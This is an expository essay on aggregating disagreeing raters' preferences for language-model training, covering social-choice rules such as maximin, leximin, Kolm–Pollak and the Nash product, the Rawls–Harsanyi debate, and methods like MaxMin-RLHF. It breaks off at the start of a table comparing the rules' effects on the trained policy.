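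Raters in the first population disagree about length, and those in the second disagree about formality, but single comparisons split 50–50 in both. Suppose each rater compares a short answer separately with two much longer ones, one slightly more formal than the short answer and one slightly less formal. Each rater in the first population picks the longer answer either both times or neither time, while each rater in the second picks it exactly once.

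Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore any goal that depends on it. The number of raters needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of features. One comparison per rater is enough if raters answer only when their preference is strong. The results extend to raters who choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but they require the developer to be able to find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

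Chidambaram and colleagues get a similar result by asking each rater to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the raters prefer longer responses and half prefer shorter ones, with a reward gap of 3 between short and medium and between medium and long. Raters split 50–50 on each pair, but they pick the medium response as the best of the three only 5% of the time, compared with a third of the time if nobody cared about length. The general result, which they take from earlier work in econometrics, requires enough variety in the responses that raters see.

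These questions take little effort to ask, since many raters already compare dozens of pairs. But Ge and colleagues note that the datasets usually don't record who made each choice, so one person's answers can't be linked. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to decide may indicate how strong the preference is.

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the example of the two populations that both chose A 53.4% of the time. But they assume that every rater's vector of feature weights has the same magnitude. No rater can then care twice as much about everything as another, so two raters with the same order of preference always have the same amount at stake. This excludes the case where raters 9 and 10 have more to lose.

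## Maximin and priority to the worst-off raters

Even if a developer could recover the average exactly, the average would still favour A. Raters 9 and 10 would get a useless answer so that the other eight could get a slightly better one. Maximin rules this out by ranking each response by its lowest score from any rater, which gives complete priority to whoever does worst. The lowest scores are −1 for A, 0.5 for B and −3 for C, so B comes first and A second.

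### Levels without units

Because maximin ignores every score above the minimum, it can rank two responses equally even when one is worse for some raters and better for none. Suppose raters 1 to 8 give a version of A a score of 0.5 instead of 1. Maximin ranks it equal to A because raters 9 and 10 are at −1 either way. *Original Position Arguments* traces this objection to Sen, who pointed out in 1970 that such a rule violates strong Pareto. Leximin avoids the problem by sorting each response's scores from lowest to highest and comparing the two lists place by place until they differ. A's list starts −1, −1, 1 and the other starts −1, −1, 0.5, so leximin ranks A higher.

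Neither rule depends on how far apart the levels are. "Neutral helpful" could be scored anywhere between "not helpful" and "helpful" and B would still win, whereas moving it to 0.61 was enough to reverse the order of the averages. But both rules need level comparability. If raters 9 and 10 were 2 points better off whatever the model answered, the averages would keep their order, but the lowest scores would become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and −3 for C, so A would win. Harsh raters cause trouble for the same reason, because maximin treats their low scores as if they were badly off.

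Relying on levels alone leaves few options. Blackorby and Bossert report that a rule that uses only levels and satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity must rank responses by one fixed place in the sorted list, such as the lowest, the third lowest or the highest. Leximin is not continuous. For three or more people, it follows from anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity. Minimal equity means that when one person gains, another loses, and the gainer is worse off than the loser both before and after, the rule must not side with the better-off person every time.

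That is stronger than it sounds. Separability means that only the two people in conflict count, and if only levels are comparable, only the order of their four utilities can matter. That order is the same in every such conflict, so the rule must settle them all the same way. If it ever sides with the worse-off person, it must always do so, however little that person gains and however much the other loses.

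### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known defence of such priority comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who denied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that larger benefits for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. He derived his principles from the original position, where people choose behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but nothing about their own characteristics or circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Rawls thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then adopt the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth, which are easier to compare than satisfaction.

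Rawls thought it reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when three conditions hold: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than they can guarantee, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He later gave the first condition only a minor role. A choice between A and B doesn't fit these conditions well. A developer can estimate from the raters how many users A will fail, and a useless answer is seldom intolerable, although an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could be.

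Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that nobody could live by the maximin rule. Someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely a crash is. In his moral example, a society can spend spare resources either on teaching mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain very little from it. The difference principle requires funding the training because the second person is worse off either way.

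In another of Harsanyi's cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi wrote that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient. That follows only if "worst off" means worst off before treatment, a weakness the education case doesn't share. If we compare outcomes, one patient dies now either way, and leximin prefers the option in which the survivor lives for decades.

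Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that didn't depend on the second. He also said that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the same choice can arise on a larger scale, as when a country must decide whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply. This is a good answer if the boundary between macro and micro depends on the number of people involved, but a weaker one if the boundary separates institutions that shape a person's whole life from single decisions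 within it.

Philosophers still disagree about what divides Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither made a technical mistake about rational choice. On his reading, Rawls's set-up expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Rawls's choosers would reject the difference principle even without any probabilities. Rawls later relied less on the choice rule. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses Rawls's later defence of the difference principle, which starts from an equal division of income and wealth and asks whether departures from it benefit everyone. A similar argument would favour B, since B gives all ten raters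 the same score and switching to A would help eight of them at the expense of two.

Harsanyi did think maximin was an acceptable approximation in practical problems such as setting income tax, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people than the utilitarian sum does.

### Choosing a principle for an AI behind a veil

Experiments can partly test Rawls's and Harsanyi's different predictions about what people would choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five such online studies with 2,508 participants, who harvested trees in groups of four from fields of unequal quality. An AI assistant could help either the players in the poorest fields or those in the richest, where it would collect the most trees overall. Some participants chose between these two principles knowing their own field,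 and others chose before they knew it.

In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely than the other participants to choose help for the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 37.6. In the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the effect was not statistically significant.

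Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that choice when it put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. References to fairness in people's explanations also predicted the choice much better than their attitudes to risk did. These results count against the view that people prefer maximin behind a veil only because they are cautious.

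The experiments support some concern for the worst-off more than they support maximin. Participants had only two options, and Weidinger and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people often supported a guaranteed minimum combined with a higher total. The principle also helped players who were disadvantaged from the start, whereas a rater whose score for a response is the lowest may be well off in every other way.

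### From institutions to single responses

Rawls intended his principle for the "basic structure" of society, its main political and economic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that scholars dispute whether private companies belong to it. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others consider how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the broader view, the policy of a model with a billion users could count as part of the basic structure, but a single answer to one prompt could not.

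The difference matters even to someone who accepts maximin. Suppose the ten raters send five prompts, and each prompt has a response like B and a response like A, which fails a different pair of raters each time. Maximin applied prompt by prompt always picks B, so each rater ends up with a total of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the model always gave A, each rater would get four good answers and one bad one, for a total of 4 − 1 = 3, and all ten would be better off. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off should therefore look at how people fare over many prompts, at least where the losses are small enough for later gains to make up for them.

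Unlike maximin over single responses, maximin over a whole policy depends on the sizes of gains, because it adds up each person's results. It therefore requires cardinal utility as well as level comparability.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought maximin into language-model training. They assumed that raters fall into a small number of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and that nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. The method first finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

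1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most likely.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

These steps repeat until the assignments settle. They require several choices from each rater and a record of who made them. The next stage trains the policy. At each round, the algorithm calculates every group's expected reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and improves the policy for that group. With r(g, y) for group g's reward, the objective for a single prompt is

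maximise over p: min over g of Σ p(y) r(g, y) − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

With many prompts, the method averages each group's reward across prompts before taking the minimum, so a group's high reward on one prompt can offset its low reward on another.

To justify this, Chakraborty and colleagues proved what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. They define a group's alignment gap as how much more the group could get from a policy trained only for it than it gets from the shared policy. The gap has a lower limit proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose the most. But when groups want different things, any shared policy leaves some of them with a gap. Maximin's choice of B, for example, leaves raters 1 to 8 half a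 point below what they could have.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences don't conflict.

A larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all the raters into the right groups. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the majority was ten times as large. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's, judging by the tastes of the first and then the second group in each pair.

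| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF scores 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the 10:1 model for the smaller group. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe a training set for MaxMin-RLHF with equal numbers in both groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could easily be chance.

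Later work confirmed that MaxMin-RLHF has trouble with small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that in the film-review task it worked about as well for the minority as for the majority only when the minority supplied roughly 20% of the data. A reward model trained on a few people's choices is inaccurate, so the policy is trained on a poor estimate of what they want. SharedRep-RLHF instead trains one shared layer on everybody's choices and adds a small set of weights for each group. With a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 when training on the true rewards. In a mathematics task, the new method did better for minorities of up to 10% but worse at 15% and 20%. The simulated groups always had a preference in common, for short reviews or correct solutions, which is the situation that best suits a shared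 layer.

*MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that using multiple reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes mixing finished policies instead. *MINT* (2026) also uses a minimum, but over several objectives rather than several people. That is a different kind of priority, because a low score on an objective such as conciseness isn't any particular person's complaint.

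### Who counts as worst off

MaxMin-RLHF depends on identifying the group with the lowest reward, but pairwise choices don't contain that information. Adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group is lowest, as happened when raters 9 and 10 were raised by 2 points. The developer therefore has to set each group's level by convention, for example by giving every group an average score of zero on the same set of responses. This choice affects which group the policy protects.

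In a lemma that seems to avoid this choice, Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal policy, q(y) exp(r(g, y)/β) rescaled to sum to 1, is the most spread out. The lemma can't hold in general, because a constant added to a group's reward changes that reward but cancels out of the group's ideal policy.

Deciding what the levels should measure is a moral question. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers each well-off customer's level by 1 and raises each poorer customer's by 20. If the levels measure only how much people like the answer, everyone starts at zero. The lowest level is then −1 with the grant and 0 without it, so under maximin the answer should omit the grant, which favors the well-off customers. If the levels also reflect people's circumstances, poorer customers might start 30 points lower. The lowest level is then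 −10 with the grant and −30 without it, so under maximin the answer should include it.

How the groups are drawn matters just as much, because MaxMin-RLHF still averages within each group. If the ten raters form two groups of five with one dissatisfied rater in each, A averages 0.6 in both groups and B averages 0.5, so A wins. If the two dissatisfied raters, 9 and 10, are in the same group, A averages only 0.2 there and B wins. Dividing people by age or country can therefore hide a minority that is spread evenly across the groups. Clustering people by their choices is better at finding such a minority, but the developer still sets the number of clusters. Using one cluster brings back the ordinary reward, and using ten makes each rater a separate group.

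### Between the average and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring the worst-off and giving them absolute priority. The Kolm–Pollak rules, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, rank responses by

−Σ over raters exp(−γ u(i, y)).

The positive parameter γ sets how much priority worse-off raters get. A small gain counts exp(γ) times as much for a rater who is one point worse off. The ranking approaches the one given by the average as γ approaches zero, and the one given by maximin as γ grows. To make the results easier to read, the table converts each total into the score that would produce the same total if all ten raters had it.

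| γ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −2.11 |
| 5 | −0.68 | 0.50 | −2.82 |
| No limit (maximin) | −1.00 | 0.50 | −3.00 |

B overtakes A at about 0.28. At that value, a person one point worse off has a claim about a third stronger. Anyone who gives the worst-off somewhat more priority than that should prefer B, and need not accept Harsanyi's extreme cases to do so.

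However, these rules need more information than either extreme. Blackorby and Bossert report that they are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability and are unaffected when everyone's utility rises by the same amount. They are affected by a change of unit. If the developer divided every score by 4, the switch from A to B would come at a γ of about 1.1, so a value of γ can be interpreted only with the score table it belongs to.

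Another compromise weights each place in the sorted list. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version that gives worse-off people more weight. In the example, B beats A once the two lowest places have more than a quarter of the total weight; they have a fifth under the average. Weithman objects that Buchak's defence relies on a form of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which he considers untenable.

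A simpler option is to rank responses by a lower quantile. A developer could use the score at the 10th percentile of raters, which puts B first, as maximin does. At the 30th percentile, the two people whom A fails no longer affect the ranking, and A comes first. Ranking by a quantile protects groups larger than the chosen percentage and gives no weight to smaller ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to predict a distribution over possible scores for each response. Training maximised the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response would exceed one drawn for the rejected response. They then tested scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

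| Reward | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the same predicted distributions and differ only in the formula. An experiment on Li and colleagues' system would have needed the same control. Changing the formula alone cut the number of harmful preferences from about 60 to 25 in 187 pairs. A second version, which assumed normally distributed scores, showed a smaller drop, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. But the disagreement in these data came from two sets of labelling instructions, so the low percentile mostly reflected whichever goal a response served worse. The result therefore shows that using a quantile can stop helpfulness from making up for harm, but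 not that it would protect a minority of people.

### Careless raters and cautious answers

Under maximin, a single label can decide the outcome. If rater 1 marked B "not helpful, harmful" by mistake or out of spite, B's minimum would fall from 0.5 to −3 and A would win. B's average would fall only to 0.15. The Kolm–Pollak rules fall between maximin and averaging. With γ at 0.3, where B is narrowly ahead, the same label would lower B's value to −0.07.

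Scoring a response by its lowest individual rating becomes less reliable as more people rate it, because one careless label can decide the score. Suppose each rater independently has a 1% chance of carelessly putting a good response in the bottom category. The chance that the response receives no such label is 90% with ten raters, 37% with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. MaxMin-RLHF is less sensitive to careless labels because it compares groups, and one person has little effect on a large group's reward. An organised set of hostile raters could still form its own cluster, and training would then optimise the policy for that cluster whenever its reward was lowest, however few people it contained.

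Honest objectors can have a similar effect. Suppose an eleventh rater thinks any real answer to the prompt is unhelpful and harmful. A, B and C then have a minimum of −3, while a refusal that everyone calls unhelpful but harmless has a minimum of −1. Maximin and leximin both choose the refusal, although ten of the eleven raters find B acceptable. The average still ranks A first at 0.27 and the refusal last at −1. On a controversial topic, a large panel will usually include someone who objects to every substantive answer, so strict maximin would push a model towards refusing.

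The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness labels is an extreme case of this. It seldom preferred a harmful response, but it agreed with raters about helpfulness only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The 1st-percentile reward avoided that failure, at least on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness didn't conflict. These figures are for reward models, so they don't show how often a policy trained on the low percentile would refuse a reasonable request.

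## The product of utilities

The Nash product gives badly served raters extra weight without giving them absolute priority. It starts from a zero point z(i) for each rater i, measures how far a response y lifts each rater above that point, and multiplies these gains:

N(y) = (u(1, y) − z(1)) × (u(2, y) − z(2)) × … × (u(n, y) − z(n)).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rule ranks responses in the same order as

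Σ log(u(i, y) − z(i)).

The nth root of the product, called the geometric mean, also gives the same order and is easier to read.

Suppose one response gives everyone a gain of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 for both. The geometric mean is 2 for the first but √(3 × 1), about 1.73, for the second, so the product favours the equal response. The two would tie if the better-off half gained 4 instead of 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on games about safety risks, reports the same pattern in the game of Chicken. Mutual cooperation often has the same sum of payoffs as an outcome where one player gives way, but mutual cooperation alone has the highest product.

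### From bargaining to social welfare

The rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who asked what two people would agree on if they could cooperate in several ways. (Nash learning from human feedback is a different idea and multiplies no utilities.) Nash measured utility by choices between gambles and set it to zero, for both people, at the outcome where they fail to cooperate. That leaves only each person's unit arbitrary, and the choice of unit must not affect the agreement. Nash added three conditions:

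- Efficiency: they do not settle on an agreement if another is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the available utilities look the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
- Independence: if they would choose an agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

Only the agreement with the largest product of utilities meets all of these conditions. The proof first rescales both utilities so that this agreement is at (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some gamble between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. Nash then draws a square around all the available points that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where the utilities sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution.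 By independence, it is also the solution for the original set.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap nine possessions. The solution leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5, a product of 60. Bill gives up a ball in the deal, worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, a higher total but a lower product of 56.

This theory describes what two equally skilled bargainers would accept. Raters don't bargain with each other, so a developer needs another reason to multiply their utilities. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) uses the product to judge outcomes for a whole society and bases it on criteria of rationality. Its zero point is an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, which is not necessarily what people would get if they failed to agree.

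Moulin's textbook chapter in *Cardinal Welfarism* shows how the product relates to the average and to maximin. Moulin looks for rules that satisfy anonymity, continuity and separability. He also requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number does not change the ranking, and that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, never makes things worse. Every rule that meets these requirements adds up one of three functions of each person's utility: uᵖ with p above 0 and at most 1, log u, or −1/u^q with q above 0. The average has p = 1, the logarithm is the limit as p or q approaches zero, and leximin is the limit as q grows.

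The table applies some of these rules to the ten raters, with the zero point at the worst category (−3). Each number is the gain that, if all ten raters had it, would be as good under that rule as their actual gains.

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average (p = 1) | 3.60 | 3.50 | 2.40 |
| Sum of square roots (p = 0.5) | 3.55 | 3.50 | 1.44 |
| Nash product | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0 |
| Sum of −1/u (q = 1) | 3.33 | 3.50 | 0 |
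| Maximin | 2.00 | 3.50 | 0 |

B wins narrowly under the product. C scores zero because four raters put it in the worst category.

### Why units drop out

Multiplying all of rater 9's gains by 100 multiplies every response's product by 100, so the order stays the same. Under the average, doubling the scores of raters 9 and 10 moved B ahead of A. Under the product, doubling their gains raises A from 3.48 to 4.00 and B from 3.50 to 4.02, so B stays ahead by the same proportion. The order depends only on percentage changes in gains. Switching from B to A raises the gain of each of raters 1 to 8 by 14% and cuts the gain of raters 9 and 10 by 43%. A developer who uses the product therefore doesn't have to say how rater 9's unit compares with rater 1's. Moulin reports that the product is the only rule with this property.

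Moulin sees this as a considerable advantage when utilities measure subjective tastes, because nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. The property suits disagreements about tone or length, but it is harder to defend when raters differ in what they need. If raters 9 and 10 are about to take a medicine, and every difference between answers matters ten times as much to them, the product still ranks the answers the same way.

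When utilities come from gambles, the product also favours people willing to take risks. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first person's utility is their share x. The second person is more cautious, and their utility is the square root of the remaining share. The product x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, so the cautious person gets only a third of the pie. This is plausible as a prediction, since someone who fears a breakdown in the talks will accept less, but it is an odd standard of fairness.

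Maximizing the product can also give strange results when people's options improve. In one of Moulin's examples, two people grow corn and each has a utility of 10. The first then becomes twice as productive. The product gives the first person 10 again and the second 15, so the more productive person gains nothing. Leximin gives them 12 each. The sum is harsher on the first person than the product is, giving them 6.7 and the second person 20. Matt and colleagues raise a related objection to the product, that a household could be allowed to supply less solar power after a grid expansion meant to benefit it.

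Instead, they maximise the smallest relative gain, meaning each person's gain as a share of the most that person could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived this rule from different axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Under this rule, the cautious person gets 38% of the pie. In the rater example, with the zero point at −3, the smallest relative gain is 57% for A and 88% for B, so B wins.

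### Where to put the zero point

Moving the zero point from −3 to −4 reverses the order of A and B. A's geometric mean becomes 4.51 and B's 4.50, although no rater changed a label. The order switches at about −3.47. A lower zero point makes everyone's gains larger, so a given loss is a smaller percentage of them. This moves the ranking closer to the one the average gives.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers must specify such a fallback for each agent and usually leave it implicit. The table compares five fallbacks for a chatbot. For the fourth, the reference policy is assumed to give A, B and C equally often.

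| Zero point | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point below the worst category (−4) | 4.51 | 4.50 | 2.63 | A |
| The worst category (−3) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0 | B |
| A harmless refusal (−1) | 0 | 1.50 | Undefined | B |
| What the reference policy gives each rater | 0.26 | Undefined | Undefined | A |
| Each rater's own lowest score for A, B or C | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | A |

As a zero point, the worst category resembles Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, and no rating can fall below it. But a single rating in that category reduces a response's score to zero, whatever the other raters think. If rater 1 put B there by mistake, B would drop from 3.50 to 0. As with maximin, this problem grows with the size of the panel. With a zero point of −4, the same mistake would lower B only from 4.50 to 3.87, but no category corresponds to −4, so nobody could check whether it was the right number.

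A refusal is closer to Nash's outcome without cooperation, because the user gets nothing from the model. Raters can also judge directly whether an answer is better than a refusal. But the product then violates strong Pareto, because A scores zero, the same as the refusal, although eight raters are better off with A and the other two are no worse off.

C is below the zero point for four raters, but four negative numbers have a positive product, so multiplying the utilities would give C a geometric mean of 2 and make it the winner. The bargaining version of the rule avoids this absurd result by allowing only responses that leave everyone above zero, which gives each rater a veto. Moulin explains that an arbitrator must accept such limits when people can leave the negotiation. A user can close the chat, but a rater has no comparable way to withdraw from a model that other people use. An eleventh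 rater who objected to every substantive answer would rule out A, B and C.

The reference policy is what people get if nobody agrees on how to train the model further. In the table's example, its answers are worth 0.83 on average to raters 1 to 6, −0.5 to raters 7 and 8, and −1.17 to raters 9 and 10. Only A improves on this for everybody. B fails because it gives the first six raters 0.5, which is less than they already get. Using the reference policy as the zero point protects the advantages of people the existing model serves well, so a developer who is training the model to remove those advantages has little reason to accept it.

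*GT-HarmBench* uses each player's lowest payoff in the game as that player's zero point. If the developer did the same with A, B and C, B would have zero utility for raters 1 to 6, who find it acceptable but prefer the other two. Adding response D, which all ten raters call unhelpful and harmful, would move every zero point to −3 and put B back in first place.

Raters would also have a reason to misstate their zero points if the developer asked for them. Moulin shows that when utilities are multiplied, a rater always benefits from claiming a higher zero point. B wins when everyone's zero point is −3, but if raters 1 to 8 claimed theirs was −2, A would win by 2.77 to 2.67.

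### Learning each party's reward

A developer can't compute the product from one pooled reward, because it requires each rater's gains separately. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) work out how to learn those gains from pairwise choices. They assume that the data record which party, a person or a group, made each choice. All parties count equally, so a group of ten has as much weight as a group of a thousand.

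The opening example has three options, X, Y and Z. Half the population values them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled choices split 50–50 on every pair, so a single reward model can't identify Y as a compromise. With a separate reward for each half, the product of the two rewards is ¼ for Y and zero for X and Z. Maximin also picks Y, but all three options still tie on the average, at ½.

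Each party follows its own Bradley-Terry model, and its reward for a response is a weighted sum of d features plus a constant. The parties' weights all lie in a shared space with only r dimensions, so one party's choices help to estimate another's reward. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the shared space and every party's weights together, by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each party's estimate, mark out the set of weights that the data make plausible.
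3. Score each policy by the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards, using the plausible weights that make this mean lowest.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step stops the algorithm from choosing a policy just because a reward was overestimated where data were scarce. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

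C × √( (r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n ).

M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons per party. Adding parties reduces the middle term, which comes from having to learn the shared space. The guarantee covers only policies that always give the same response to a given prompt.

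They prove the same upper bound for the utilitarian and maximin versions, and conclude that the choice between the three rules is mainly moral, with little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. That would remove one practical argument for averaging, that it might need less data. But an equal upper bound doesn't show that the three rules are equally hard to learn, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. Small errors matter far more to the product when a party's expected reward is close to zero.

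To rule that case out, Zhong and colleagues add the same positive constant to every party's reward. Choice data cannot determine this constant, just as they cannot determine the groups' levels under maximin. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different best policies and that their guarantees hold only for the one chosen. The constant sets the zero point, so choosing 4 instead of 3 could change the winner, as it did for A and B.

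Adding a fixed constant also weakens the product's main attraction. Suppose the constant is 3, which puts the zero point at −3, and raters 9 and 10 hurry and are a third as consistent as the others. The fitted model would shrink their scores for A and B from −1 and 0.5 to −0.33 and 0.17. Adding 3 gives 2.67 and 3.17, which makes their loss from A look small, and A wins with a geometric mean of 3.69 to B's 3.43. This would not happen if the zero point were a response that the raters also compared, because that response's score would shrink by the same factor.

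The algorithm takes each party's expected reward over all prompts and multiplies these together. As with maximin, this can reverse the result of comparing single responses. In the earlier example with five prompts, the product over whole policies picks A, whereas the product for each prompt, with the zero point at −3, picks B every time.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three clusters. The method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than methods that pooled the parties' choices, and the gap remained with 3,000 comparisons per party. Its policies also scored higher on the average and maximin criteria. This is evidence for keeping the parties' data separate, but it doesn't show whether the product is the best rule to apply afterwards.

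They did not train a language model, and the method would need a lot of computation at that scale. Xiong and Singh's *Projection Optimization* (2025) points out that optimising the combined reward directly is computationally demanding, and that a developer who changes the rule has to retrain.

### Training on a product

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a product of two utilities, the user's and the model's, so the product doesn't combine the utilities of different raters. The reward was √(U × L). The user's welfare, U, combined answer quality (weighted 0.5), length (0.2) and the delay caused by long reasoning (0.3). The model's welfare, L, combined quality (0.4), length (0.2) and how well the model carried out a prescribed form of reasoning (0.4). In that reasoning, the model wrote down payoffs for itself and the user and picked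 the actions whose payoffs had the highest geometric mean.

Compared with the baselines, this raised the geometric mean by 7.2% on four task types similar to the training data and by 10.5% on three other datasets. Answer quality, partly scored by another language model, rose by 4.9% and 7.4%. In a user study, satisfaction rose by 11.3%. The rise in the geometric mean is weak evidence, because training directly optimized it. The quality and satisfaction results are more informative, but they reflect the new reasoning format as well as the new reward. U and L overlap heavily, since both reward good answers of a suitable length. Maximizing their product is therefore easier than balancing raters who want opposite things.

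*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to apply Nash's solution to several training objectives. At each step, the algorithm searches for a change to the model that maximises the product of the objectives' improvements, and it gives less weight to objectives that are already improving quickly. The zero point is the model before the step, which avoids an arbitrary constant. But the objectives are qualities of a response, so the method protects a group of people only if the developer gives that group its own objective.

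Experiments with simpler learning agents give a better idea of what changes when a developer selects by the product. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that learn to share resources in games. It selects learning methods and settings either by total return or by Nash welfare, with 5 added to each return before multiplying. In a game called Clean Up, selecting by total return led to 1,405 apples collected and a Nash welfare of 65. Selecting by Nash welfare led to 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, and a Nash welfare of 270, because the agents shared the apples much more evenly. In another game, Commons Harvest, selecting by Nash welfare made the agents equal by lowering their output to that of an ordinary learning algorithm.

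## How the rule changes what the policy produces

When a rule ranks B above A, how often users see B still depends on how far apart the two rewards are and how heavily the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference policy.

### From rewards to probabilities

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and β is 0.5. Each response's probability is then proportional to exp(2r), where r is its reward. If r is the average across raters, exp(2r) is 3.32 for A, 2.72 for B and 0.30 for C, a total of 6.34. The trained policy therefore gives A 3.32/6.34 of the time, or 52%. The table repeats the calculation for other rules. Its last column shows the average score that raters 9 and 10 get from each policy. Before training, that average was −1.17.

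| Rule | Rewards for A, B, C | A | B | C | Raters 9–10 |
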